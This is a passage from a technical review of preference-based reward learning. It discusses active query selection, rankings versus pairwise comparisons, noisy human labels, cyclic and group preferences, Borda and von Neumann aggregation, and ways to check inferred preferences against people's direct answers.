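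This makes it practical to learn separate weights for each user, which could be useful in homes. ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* found that preferences for how robots move in household tasks should be highly individualized. But only the user saves effort, because someone still has to define the objectives and write a reward for each, which preference learning was meant to avoid.

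### Spread and worst cases

In the airport example, the road takes 54 minutes on average and the subway takes 60. If travel time is the only objective, a person with linear preferences must prefer the road or, if the difference is below their threshold, call the two indistinguishable. But many people with a flight to catch would take the subway to avoid a 10 per cent chance of a three-hour trip, and the assumption of linear preferences excludes that choice.

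Suppose the road costs $10 and the subway $5, and cost is the second objective. From the person's choice of the subway, a program that assumes linear weights will infer that they would accept a delay of more than six minutes to save $5. It will then predict that they prefer the subway to a train that always takes 55 minutes and costs $10, because the subway saves $5 for a delay of only five minutes. But this person doesn't care about money and only wants to arrive reliably, so they would take the train. The linear model fits the first answer perfectly, so the program can't detect the error unless it also asks about the train.

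The k + 1 representation creates another problem because it preserves only the average. Suppose return is the only objective and a policy produces each of t1 to t9 equally often, for an average return of 5. The definition allows a program to represent this policy by t5 alone, by t4 and t6 with equal weights, or by t1 and t9 with equal weights. A person with linear preferences would value all three sets equally. Someone who dislikes risk would probably like the first and reject the third, so their answer would depend on which set the program showed them.

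An extra objective can sometimes fix this. If the program adds a penalty for trips longer than 90 minutes, the average penalty depends on how often such trips occur. Someone who considers a late arrival as bad as 100 extra minutes would then count the road as 54 + 10 = 64 minutes and choose the subway. The program would have to search for one more ratio and include one more trajectory in each set. But no fixed penalty can represent every attitude to risk. A person who judges policies by their worst trajectory treats a crash in one trip out of ten the same as a crash in one out of 1,000, whereas an average penalty is 100 times larger in the first case. Variance can't be added as an objective in this way either, because it measures how far each trajectory is from the policy's own average, which differs between policies.

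### Objectives missing from the list

An important objective can easily be left out. *Promptable Behaviors* doesn't include success in finding the object among its weighted objectives, because it treats success as a default expectation. Yet the robot succeeded in 68 per cent of episodes when house exploration had four times the weight of each other objective, and in only 50 per cent when safety had that priority. A user who asks for a safe robot therefore gets one that fails more often, and can't use a weight to express that success matters.

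Even a listed objective may not measure what its name suggests. In the scenario with the sleeping child, the user wants the robot to be quiet. The closest objective is safety, but its reward is a penalty based on the number of nearby spots the robot can't reach. This encourages the robot to keep clear of furniture and walls, which should prevent some noisy collisions, but the reward doesn't measure noise. If two trajectories have the same totals on all five objectives and only one wakes the child, no choice of weights can make the program rank the quiet one higher.

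## Choosing which comparisons to ask and how many options to show

Choosing pairs at random wastes many comparisons. If the reward model already gives a probability of 0.99 that the person will prefer one of two clips, the answer will probably add very little. With active selection, the program scores many possible questions and asks only the most useful ones. It can also get more information from each question by showing more than two options.

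### Asking where reward models disagree

The simplest score uses an ensemble, a group of reward models like the three that Kompatscher and colleagues used to suggest group comparisons. Each model predicts, for every possible pair, the probability that the person prefers the first clip, and the program asks about the pairs whose predictions have the largest variance. Three models that predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107, while three that all predict 0.5 have none. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

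Choosing comparisons on which models disagree has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, but their tests suggested that it worsened performance on some tasks. It helped in Choi and colleagues' tests on Sweep, the task on which LiRE performed worse than separate pairs. One possible problem is that models also disagree about odd behaviour that a good policy will never produce, and labels on such clips do little to improve the final policy.

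### Expected information gain

Bıyık proposes choosing the question whose answer should provide the most information about the reward function. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, use the same idea for simulated robots. For a reward function r and an answer y, the expected information gain is

I(r; y) = H(y) − E_r[H(y | r)]

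H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. If one of the two possible answers has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The first H term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, given the labels so far. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward function r. The difference is the expected amount of information the answer gives about r.

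In the delivery robot example, the routes have speed and smoothness scores of 8 and 2 (route a), 2 and 8 (b), 6 and 6 (c), and 4 and 4 (d). We assume there are only two candidate reward functions, both equally likely. The return is the speed score under one and the smoothness score under the other. The second and third columns give the Bradley–Terry probability that the person picks the first option.

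| Question | If speed counts | If smoothness counts | H(y) | Average H(y given r) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| a or c | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| c or d | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| c or another run of c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The program presents a and b for comparison. If the person picks a, the probability that speed counts rises from 50 to 99.8 per cent. Comparing c and d would be useless because both candidates make the same prediction, not because the answer is fairly predictable.

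Disagreement and information gain often select the same questions, but not always. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same variance as predictions of 0.6 and 1, but the information gain is 0.15 bits for the first pair and 0.24 for the second, because the second includes a candidate that makes the answer certain. In practice, there are too many possible reward functions to list in a table, so Liu and colleagues represent them with an ensemble of reward models.

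### Uncertain questions can be hard questions

The answers to the first and last questions in the table are equally uncertain, at 1 bit each. A program that selected questions only by this uncertainty might therefore ask the person to choose between two runs of the same route, where they can only guess. That question has zero information gain because knowing the reward function wouldn't make the answer any easier to predict.

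This protection depends on how well the formula models the person's mistakes. If one reward model predicts a lead of 3 for the first of two clips and another predicts a lead of 3 for the second, the formula assumes the choice will be easy for the person. But the clips may look almost identical to the person, and then the answer will be close to random.

Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by controlling which clips the program can choose from. Their planner simulates many action sequences with a learned model of the environment, keeps the most promising, and repeats the search around them. By the last round, the simulated trajectories are very similar, which could make labels unreliable. The program therefore saves trajectories from every round, including the poor ones. The robot doesn't have to carry out any of them before the person compares them.

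In a simple maze, this system reached 100 per cent success with 60 comparisons and 30 training runs. PEBBLE, a method that learns from the robot's actual behaviour, needed 200 runs with the same number of comparisons. However, the 30 runs exclude the 1,000 that Liu and colleagues had already used to learn the model of the environment. The test doesn't include randomly chosen comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the selection method helped. The simulated labeller made no mistakes and skipped pairs with similar returns.

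A question can also be hard because the person's real preference isn't among the candidates. Someone who cares equally about speed and smoothness values routes a and b at 5 each, so they are equally likely to give either answer to the question with the highest gain. Yet after a single answer, the program assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to a wrong reward function. If the person later gives the opposite answer, the probabilities return to 50 per cent and the program selects the same question again.

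### Batches without near-duplicates

If the program refits its models after every answer, the person has to wait between questions. Choosing questions in batches avoids this delay, but the questions with the highest individual scores are often near-duplicates. In a large collection of recordings, the top ten might all compare some run of route a with some run of route b. The first has a gain of 0.98 bits, but once the person has answered it, the second has a gain of only 0.02 bits.

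One of Bıyık's batch methods uses a determinantal point process, a random selection rule that favours sets of high-scoring but dissimilar items. For two questions with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the chance of selection is proportional to

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

With equal quality scores, two questions with a similarity of 0.2 are about ten times as likely to be selected together as two with a similarity of 0.95.

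Liu and colleagues take the pairs with the highest gain. They save trajectories at a different random moment in each episode, so the questions vary between episodes. But all the pairs from one episode start in the same state, and the rule doesn't prevent two of them from being almost the same.

### Ranking with about d log n comparisons

Well-chosen questions help most when a few features determine the preferences. Suppose 100 trajectories have known scores for speed and smoothness, and the person values each at w × speed + (1 − w) × smoothness, where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The preference between any two trajectories switches at no more than one value of w. For routes a and c, the switch is at w = 2/3.

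The 4,950 pairs therefore divide the range of w into at most 4,951 intervals, and every w in the same interval gives the same ranking. The program asks about the pair whose switching point is in the middle of those that remain, and each answer rules out half the remaining intervals. After at most 13 answers, only one interval is left, and it determines all 4,950 preferences. Without the features, any method needs at least 525 answers to guarantee this.

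Asking questions at random loses most of this advantage. The program can't determine the complete ranking until the person has answered the two questions whose switching points are closest to w on either side. If all 4,950 pairs have different switching points, it takes about 3,300 random questions on average, without repeats, to include both.

Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak proved a general version in 2011. They represent each of n items as a point in d-dimensional space, with one dimension per feature, and assume that the person has an ideal point in this space and always prefers the closer item. The number of possible rankings then grows roughly as n^(2d), compared with n! without these assumptions. Their algorithm considers one pair at a time and asks about it only if the earlier answers don't already determine which item the person prefers. For a randomly selected ranking, this takes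 on the order of d log n questions on average. With five features and 100 items, d log₂ n is about 33, although the actual number of questions also depends on a constant factor.

The result assumes that the program knows the relevant features and that preferences follow the geometric rule. The basic version also assumes correct answers, but Jamieson and Nowak give a version that only needs each answer to be probably right. In the example with 13 answers, feedback efficiency is 381, far higher than for any ranked list. However, all 4,937 derived pairs depend on the two scores, so some will be wrong if the person also cares about noise.

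Early mistakes matter more. If the person gets the first of the 13 questions wrong and the rest right, the final ranking reverses about a quarter of all pairs on average. Later questions are harder because their switching points are closer to w, but a wrong answer to one affects fewer pairs.

### Showing more than two options

The standard model for answers about several options is the Plackett–Luce model for ranked lists, which assumes that the person repeatedly picks the best of the remaining segments. The last choice is a Bradley–Terry comparison between the two remaining segments, so the model assumes that the person compares the two lowest-ranked segments as carefully as if they had seen only those two.

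Showing more options doesn't help much if the person names only the best one. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how many questions it takes to find an item within ε of the best among n, with an error probability of at most δ. With winner-only answers, this number grows as (n/ε²) ln(1/δ), whether each question shows two items or all n. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds a similar limit for ranking all the items. When k options are nearly equal, each wins only about one time in k, so a larger set covers more items but provides less evidence about each. Asking the person to rank the top few does reduce the number of questions.

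### Whole rankings or separate pairs

To train InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI split people's rankings into pairs instead of fitting each ranking whole. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge to the true reward if the reward is linear in known features and the Plackett–Luce model holds. With many rankings, fitting each one whole gives lower-variance estimates.

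Splitting a ranking into pairs loses some information because it treats the pairs as independent. For three segments with returns of 3, 2 and 1, three independent Bradley–Terry answers would form a cycle 13 per cent of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, and the whole-ranking model accounts for this.

The smaller variance doesn't always lead to better results in practice. Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods in their robot experiments. Later theory also gives a reason to prefer pairs when the program chooses which options to show.

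### A guarantee that improves with more options

A ranking of eight options contains 28 pairs, so it should be more useful than a single comparison, but earlier guarantees didn't reflect this. For example, the error bound in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024) gets larger as K, the number of options in each set, increases. The method chooses these sets by D-optimal design, which aims to make the region of plausible reward weights as small as possible. Its algorithm searches only random samples of the possible sets, because 100 items contain about 75 million sets of five.

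Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound that gets smaller. In each of T rounds, their program receives a situation, such as a prompt for a language model, and selects up to K responses for the person to rank. The reward is linear in d known features, and the answers follow the Plackett–Luce model. After the last round, the program returns a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward in each situation.

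To select a set, the program starts with the pair that has the highest uncertainty score. It then adds one response at a time as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. The final policy's average shortfall from the best possible reward is, apart from logarithmic factors and a second term, at most proportional to

(d/T) √(Σ 1/|S_t|)

where |S_t| is the number of options in round t and the sum runs over all rounds. If every round has K options, this equals d/√(KT). Lee and colleagues also proved a lower limit, which shows that no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than d/(K√T). The table uses their comparison of the earlier bounds, although Thekumparampil and colleagues' bound concerns prediction error rather than the policy's shortfall.

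| Result | Dependence on K | Change from 2 to 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, upper bound | K² | 16 times as large |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues, upper bound | K³ | 64 times as large |
| Lee and colleagues, upper bound | 1/√K | half as large |
| Lee and colleagues, lower limit | 1/K | a quarter as large |

The earlier bounds were upper limits, so they did not imply that showing more options makes learning worse. Their proofs were too loose to show a benefit.

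Lee and colleagues proved guarantees with the same main term for whole rankings and for rankings split into pairs. Splitting rankings into pairs makes the second term smaller and lets the program score a set without averaging over all the rankings the person might give. But even with pairs, for five features, five options per round and the smallest weight limit the theory allows, the second term remains larger than the main term for about 20 million rounds if we ignore constants and logarithms. The guarantee is therefore of little use for realistic numbers of labels, and the experiments are more informative.

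The first experiment simulated 200 rounds with five features and 100 possible responses. The shortfall decreased as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5 and rankings split into pairs, the average shortfalls over 20 runs were:

- 0.02 for Lee and colleagues' selected sets
- 0.07 for random sets of five
- 0.13 for pairs that combined the response with the highest estimated reward and a random one
- 0.16 for Thekumparampil and colleagues' method, which wasn't designed for changing situations

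Random sets of five did better than the pairs, so larger sets can help even without careful selection. Selection then reduced the shortfall further.

The second experiment used two collections of real questions and answers, with three options per round and 20,000 rounds. On a rescaled measure, the selected sets had shortfalls of 0.22 on one collection and 0.17 on the other, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random sets. A reward model produced all the rankings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would rank larger sets as consistently or how long they would take.

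### Finding the best policy

Getting a robot to do a task well doesn't require ranking all its possible behaviour. In best-policy identification, only the quality of the final policy counts, not behaviour during learning. Zhu and colleagues showed that with a fixed set of comparisons, the policy that maximises the fitted rewards in some cases falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, because the data hardly cover some options. Lowering the estimated rewards of those options before choosing a policy can give a better result if the data cover the good options. If new comparisons are possible, the program can instead ask about the options that the data hardly cover.

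*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, then runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. The algorithm has strong theoretical guarantees but takes too much computation to be practical.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, replace this search with random draws:

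1. From a stored set of comparisons, the program estimates how likely different reward functions and different models of the environment are.
2. It draws two combinations of a reward function and an environment model according to these probabilities, and computes the best policy for each.
3. Each policy produces one trajectory, and the person says which is better.
4. The program updates the probabilities and repeats the process. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most likely combination.

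Early on, the two draws tend to differ, so the person compares different kinds of behaviour. As the evidence grows, the draws become more alike, and the person mainly compares policies that could still be the best.

The method uses one number for how consistently a person follows their own standard and another for how close that standard is to the true reward. More answers from the same person average out inconsistency but can't correct a mistaken standard. If the aim is to learn that person's own taste, inconsistency is the only kind of error.

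For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and E new comparisons, the main bound on the final policy's shortfall scales as √(S²AH³/E). Even a small task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps would need about 200,000 comparisons to reduce this expression to 1. Stored comparisons multiply the bound by a factor that shrinks exponentially with their number. With 200 stored answers from a nearly perfect judge, the probability this factor is based on is below 10⁻²⁰, and its formula doesn't depend on the number of states. Since 200 answers seem too few for a task with thousands of states, this part of the theory deserves caution.

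The practical version approximates the draws by refitting the models to random subsets of the comparisons. In two small control tasks, with 1,000 stored comparisons and five runs, it had a lower shortfall than two earlier methods. It had an advantage over one of them, which couldn't use the stored comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that developers of large models usually collect preferences in fixed batches, so choosing each question after the previous answer is often impractical.

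### What a longer question costs

Chen and colleagues also studied a version in which the program runs n policies at a time and the person compares every pair of their trajectories. For the same number of trajectories, the part of their bound that concerns preferences shrinks by a factor of √n. With n = 9, that part is a third as large, but the person gives eight times as many labels per trajectory. This is worthwhile when running the robot is expensive, but it doesn't make each label more informative.

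Rankings have a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues' upper bound depends only on KT, the total number of options shown. Under that bound, ranking eight clips is worth as much as comparing four separate pairs, and the person watches eight clips either way. The lower bound allows the ranking to be worth as many as 16 pairs, which would take 32 clips.

If ranking eight clips is only as informative as four pairwise comparisons, the ranking may well take longer than the four pairs. Sorting eight clips can require 16 mental comparisons, while four pairs require four. Let s be the time to understand a new question and j the time for one mental comparison. Excluding viewing time, the four pairs take 4s + 4j and the ranking takes s + 16j, so the ranking is faster only if j is less than a quarter of s. The person also has to remember eight clips, and replaying forgotten ones adds time. If the ranking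 is as informative as 16 pairs, it is faster for any s and j unless the person has to replay a lot.

Rankings are therefore most promising when the options share a lot of context. For example, a person ranking eight language model answers to the same prompt reads the prompt only once. Simulated robots can also start repeatedly from the same state, but Katkuri and colleagues chose not to rely on this because they want their method to work on physical robots, which are hard to reset exactly. One-second clips from different situations share little context, so pairs or small sets are probably better for them.

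These calculations aren't enough to decide how many options to show, because they leave out how accuracy changes as the list gets longer. People may rank the first few clips carefully and the rest almost at random, which the Plackett–Luce model doesn't allow for. A researcher could test this by asking each person to compare some neighbouring clips from the bottom of their ranking again, as separate pairs.

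## Where inferred preferences depart from the person's own judgements

An inferred preference can be wrong because the person made a mistake on another question, or because the assumption behind the inference does not hold, even though every answer was sincere.

### How one wrong answer spreads through a sorted list

Suppose a list holds 15 trajectories in the correct order, from s1 (the worst) to s15 (the best), and the program inserts a new one that is better than all of them. Binary insertion first compares it with s8. If the person wrongly prefers s8, the search continues among s1 to s7. The person then correctly prefers the new trajectory to s4, s6 and s7, so the program places it between s7 and s8. This reverses 8 of the new trajectory's 15 pairs, one that the person labelled wrongly and seven that the program inferred from that label.

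Later mistakes do less damage. The table shows the effect of a single wrong answer at each step. The last column gives the chance of that mistake under the Bradley–Terry model if the returns of the 16 trajectories run from 1 to 16.

| Question | Compared with | Pairs reversed if only this answer is wrong | Chance of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s8 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | s12 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | s14 | 2 | 12% |
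| 4 | s15 | 1 | 27% |

Under this model, the most harmful mistakes are also the rarest, because the first question is easy for a trajectory that belongs at the top. But people also look away or press the wrong key. If they answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they get the first question wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues simulated random errors of this kind and found that LiRE withstood them better than separate pairs did.

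### Asking again, and what it costs

Errors in the answers can be reduced by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and the majority of nine only 0.09 per cent. Sorting 16 trajectories takes up to 49 comparisons, and getting all of them right with 95 per cent probability takes nine answers per comparison, or 441 labels. Stopping each comparison once one option has five votes reduces the total to about 270. The 16 trajectories form only 120 pairs, so for a list this short, asking about every pair twice would take fewer labels (240).

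For long lists, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a better method, which applies when each answer has the same fixed probability of being wrong, independently of the others. Repeating every comparison often enough to sort n items reliably takes on the order of n log² n answers. The paper's method takes on the order of n log n, the same rate as sorting without errors. It also inserts items one at a time, using a version of binary search that tolerates wrong answers, so the chance of misplacing any one item is much smaller than 1/n.

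A simpler check for a single insertion is to ask the person to compare the new trajectory with each of its two neighbours again, which takes two extra labels instead of four. If exactly one answer was wrong, one of these neighbours is always the trajectory that the person misjudged the new one against, as happened with s8, so the person gets a chance to correct the mistake. But the neighbours of a correctly placed trajectory are its closest competitors, so the check often raises false alarms.

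Repeating a question also helps less when the two trajectories have similar returns. If the returns differ by 1, the majority of nine answers drawn from a Bradley–Terry model is still wrong 6.5 per cent of the time. Repetition also removes only the errors that change from one answer to the next, and someone who overlooked a small collision the first time may well overlook it again or remember their earlier answer.

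Short lists limit the damage from a wrong answer without repeated questions, because the answer can't affect pairs outside its list. If the program sorts the 16 trajectories into four lists of four, one wrong answer during an insertion reverses at most two pairs. This takes up to 20 labels, compared with 49 for a single list, but it yields only 24 pairs instead of 120.

### How consistently people judge trajectories

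In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how often people repeat their own judgements. Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Each person also saw ten of their earlier pairs again. Half the participants used a plain interface with two videos side by side, and they gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. The other half used FARPLS, an interface that marks key moments such as collisions and shows unusual features of each trajectory, and they gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time.

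These rates limit how faithful any method can be. If a person has a stable preference on every pair but answers wrongly with probability e, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 79 per cent then implies that e is about 12 per cent, and 89 per cent implies about 6 per cent. With the plain interface, even a method that recovered every true preference would match only about 88 per cent of new answers. If the errors are concentrated on a few difficult pairs, the average error rate must be above 12 per cent and the limit below 88 per cent.

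The plain-interface group was about as confident as the FARPLS group, so people don't seem to notice their own inconsistency. But it isn't clear which part of FARPLS helped. It also showed users after each check whether they had been consistent, which may have made them more careful, and they took 39 per cent longer.

Someone who always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a is perfectly consistent by this measure, which checks only whether answers repeat, but their preferences are not transitive. Mistakes can also produce cycles when a person's true preferences are transitive. If each answer is wrong with probability e, three answers about three trajectories form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is about one triple in ten at 12 per cent errors. The study drew its pairs from 30 trajectories, so under random assignment each person would have judged all three pairs of about 56 triples. Mistakes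 alone would then produce about six cycles per person, so only a much higher count would be evidence of circular preferences.

Preferences can also change during a session. Lyu and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who had labelled 36 pairs each. One of them had considered it essential that the robot not knock the can over, until he saw that the robot could push it down and still pick it up. A change like this can invalidate a chain of inferences, as with these three trajectories:

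| Trajectory | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 8 seconds |
| b | 2 | 4 seconds |
| c | 0 | 6 seconds |

Early on, the person judges trajectories by collisions and prefers a to b. Later, they judge by speed and prefer b to c. The program infers from these labels that they prefer a to c. Both labels were right when the person gave them, but the inferred preference is wrong by either criterion, because c is faster than a and free of collisions.

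Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, report signs that scoring standards drifted among 50 people who scored game-playing agents in real time, for five or ten minutes per game. They mapped short clips by visual similarity and found that nearly identical clips often received very different scores at different times. The effect was weaker in a bowling game than in two games that involved exploring. They show this in plots but give no rate of inconsistency. The evidence also comes from scores, which are more vulnerable to a shifting scale than comparisons are. In addition, two clips that look alike may deserve different scores because of what the agent did before.

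Their remedy was to compare scores only within windows of ten clips, or about five seconds, and to treat small differences as ties. For the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained on the resulting comparisons performed better in all three games than agents trained on the raw scores. With all 50 evaluators, they performed slightly worse than the raw-score agents in one game. Removing either the time window or the ties lowered performance. A program that chains comparisons could similarly combine only labels from the same part of a session.

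Neither study measured how often people's preferences between trajectories are circular, so the transitivity that SeqRank and LiRE assume remains largely untested for trajectories.

### Keeping cycles instead of removing them

Some preference cycles come from a sensible rule and would remain however many times the person was asked. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose three behaviours score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first beats the second on position and speed, the second beats the third on position and stability, and the third beats the first on speed and stability.

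No ranking can fit a cycle, so the von Neumann winner is instead a mixture of options, with a probability for each, that no other option or mixture beats more than half the time. If M_ij is the probability that the person prefers option i to option j, the mixture p solves

max over p of min over q of Σ Σ p_i q_j M_ij

where q is any competing mixture. The value is always exactly ½. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, whatever the preferences. If one option beats all the others more than half the time, the mixture consists of that option alone.

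For example, suppose a beats b 90 per cent of the time, b beats c 60 per cent of the time, and c beats a 70 per cent of the time. The winner is a mixture of 1/7 a, 2/7 b and 4/7 c. Against a, b wins 10 per cent of the time, 40 percentage points below even, and c wins 70 per cent, 20 points above even. Because c has twice b's weight in the mixture, the two cancel. The mixture also breaks even against b and against c. A Borda ranking would put a first because of its large win over b, even though the person usually prefers c to a.

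The agent that Swamy and colleagues trained against its own recent behaviour was approaching a mixture of this kind. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the general problem reduces to a game between two agents, each trying to produce the preferred trajectory, so existing algorithms for such games can find the winner. Colaço Carr and colleagues make the calculation easier by defining preferences between single moments instead of whole trajectories. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, the standard method must consider 1,024 policies, while theirs solves a system with 31 variables. They tested a version for larger tasks on 13 simulated problems, two of which had circular preferences, but did not test it with human labels.

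For someone with few labels, the main drawback of this approach is that it gives up transitivity, so the program can no longer derive new pairs from labelled ones. Without further assumptions, the program has to estimate M_ij for every pair. According to *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020), the number of comparisons then has to grow roughly as the square of the number of options.

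It is also unclear whether people want the mixture. The theory assumes linearity, meaning that a mixture's chance of beating an option is the average of its members' chances. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with five driving policies. In the first round, 50 people compared every pair, and policy C was the von Neumann winner. Under linearity, no mixture could beat C more than half the time. But in a second round, 27 of 41 people preferred a mixture that mostly switched between C and another policy. If people had been indifferent, there would have been a 3 per cent chance of at least that many preferring the mixture, though people clearly preferred C to the only other mixture tested. The mixtures also changed policy every 18 steps during a drive, so people were judging a new driving style. Linearity would be more plausible for a car that picked one policy at random for the whole trip.

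### One ranking for several people

Many reward models learn from the labels of several people, who can disagree with each other even if each person's preferences are transitive. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method handles this disagreement by implicitly ranking the options by their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Let M_ij be the share of people who prefer option i to option j, and let P_ij be the probability that the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives to the same preference. If every pair counts equally and each option has its own free reward, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when, for every i,

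Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j M_ij

The right-hand side is the option's Borda score, apart from a constant factor and the half point for comparison with itself. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts. All options face the same opponents, so an option with a higher reward always has more predicted wins. The order of the rewards is therefore the same as the order of the Borda scores, even if no Bradley–Terry model fits the data.

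*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two. The Borda ranking therefore puts red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when the actual figure is 40 per cent.

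The five people make 15 judgements. The order red, blue, green agrees with 10 of them, and blue, red, green agrees with 11. No order agrees with more, so no method can exceed 73 per cent faithfulness to individual people here.

The result depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If the program compared only red and blue, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding a near-copy of green that everyone ranks just below it would widen red's lead from one win to three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects among the known weaknesses of Borda-like methods. Clone effects matter for trajectories because a collection of recordings often contains many near-copies of the same behaviour, such as a robot falling over, and nobody chose their number with the ranking in mind.

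### Objections and alternatives to the Borda ranking

Overriding a majority isn't always a fault. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda choice as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. In the example, two people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. But the Borda choice isn't always the best compromise. In a case from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), one option comes second in all three rankings and has the highest total value. It loses to an option that comes first twice and last once, because the rankings don't show that second place was almost as good as first.

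Another reply is that the standard method does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this result from Xiao and colleagues (2025). With one label per pair, however, the only majority in the data is one person's answer. Suppose the program asks a random member of the group about each pair of colours. The labels put red first 40 per cent of the time, put blue first 36 per cent, and form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent, although none of the five people has circular preferences. A program that derives pairs by transitivity from such labels may combine one person's taste with another's and produce a preference that neither holds.

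The Borda result also assumes exact data on the share of people who hold each preference, and a reward model that can give each option any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from features, which can make the problem worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in known features. In their construction, the fitted model ranks one option above another that everyone prefers. The two options have almost identical features, so ordering them correctly barely improves the fit, and the fitting process sets the weights to suit other pairs instead.

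*Jackpot!* proposes using the von Neumann winner for groups, where it is called the maximal lottery. In the example, this always chooses blue, because 60 per cent of people prefer it to each alternative, so the other two people always get their last choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore proposes policies that reflect the size of each group. An exactly proportional policy would choose blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. That could work for a robot that serves many households, but people who share one robot might prefer a predictable compromise.

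To combine people's feedback, Ji and Chen trained a reward model for each of the 50 evaluators, had every model vote on each pair of clips, and used the average vote as a label between 0 and 1. Training on these labels worked better than training on the majority vote alone. In the two exploration games, but not in bowling, it also worked better than pooling all the data. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to average votes is still subject to the Borda result. This probably did little harm here because the games had clear goals, so the evaluators differed more in attention than in taste.

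### Checking inferred preferences against direct answers

To measure how well derived preferences match the person's own judgements, a program can set aside a random sample of derived pairs, ask the person about them, and leave the answers out of training. The sample has to come from the derived pairs because accuracy on the labelled pairs is a poor predictor of accuracy on the derived ones.

Suppose 50 such questions agree with the derived pairs 75 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in the new answers. If the person's error rate is e and a derived pair matches their true preference with probability q, the expected agreement is

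q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With e at 12 per cent, agreement of 75 per cent implies that q is about 83 per cent. To estimate e, the program has to repeat some questions, which uses more of the budget. With only 50 answers, the margin of error on the agreement is about 12 percentage points, so q could be anywhere from about 67 to 99 per cent.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient applies the same idea to a reward function and also takes ties into account. Suppose a reward function and a person agree on 14 of 20 pairs and disagree on 3. The reward function alone ties one pair, and the person alone ties two. The coefficient is then

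(14 − 3) / √[(14 + 3 + 1)(14 + 3 + 2)] = 11 / √342 ≈ 0.59

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, also defines it for preferences between distributions of trajectories, so it can check preferences between policies. The coefficient works with partial rankings, so it suits a small sample of direct answers.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward function for the simulated moon landing to match an expert's preferences. All of them could see the returns of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. The difference was statistically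 significant despite the small groups, and the six also reported a lower workload.

Once someone adjusts a reward function to raise the coefficient on certain pairs, an independent check requires another sample that played no part in the design. A low score on that sample could mean that the derived pairs are wrong or that the reward model generalised badly. Comparing the derived pairs with the direct answers would distinguish these causes.

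The researchers also turned the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC. For labels y of 1 or −1, the program maximises the average of

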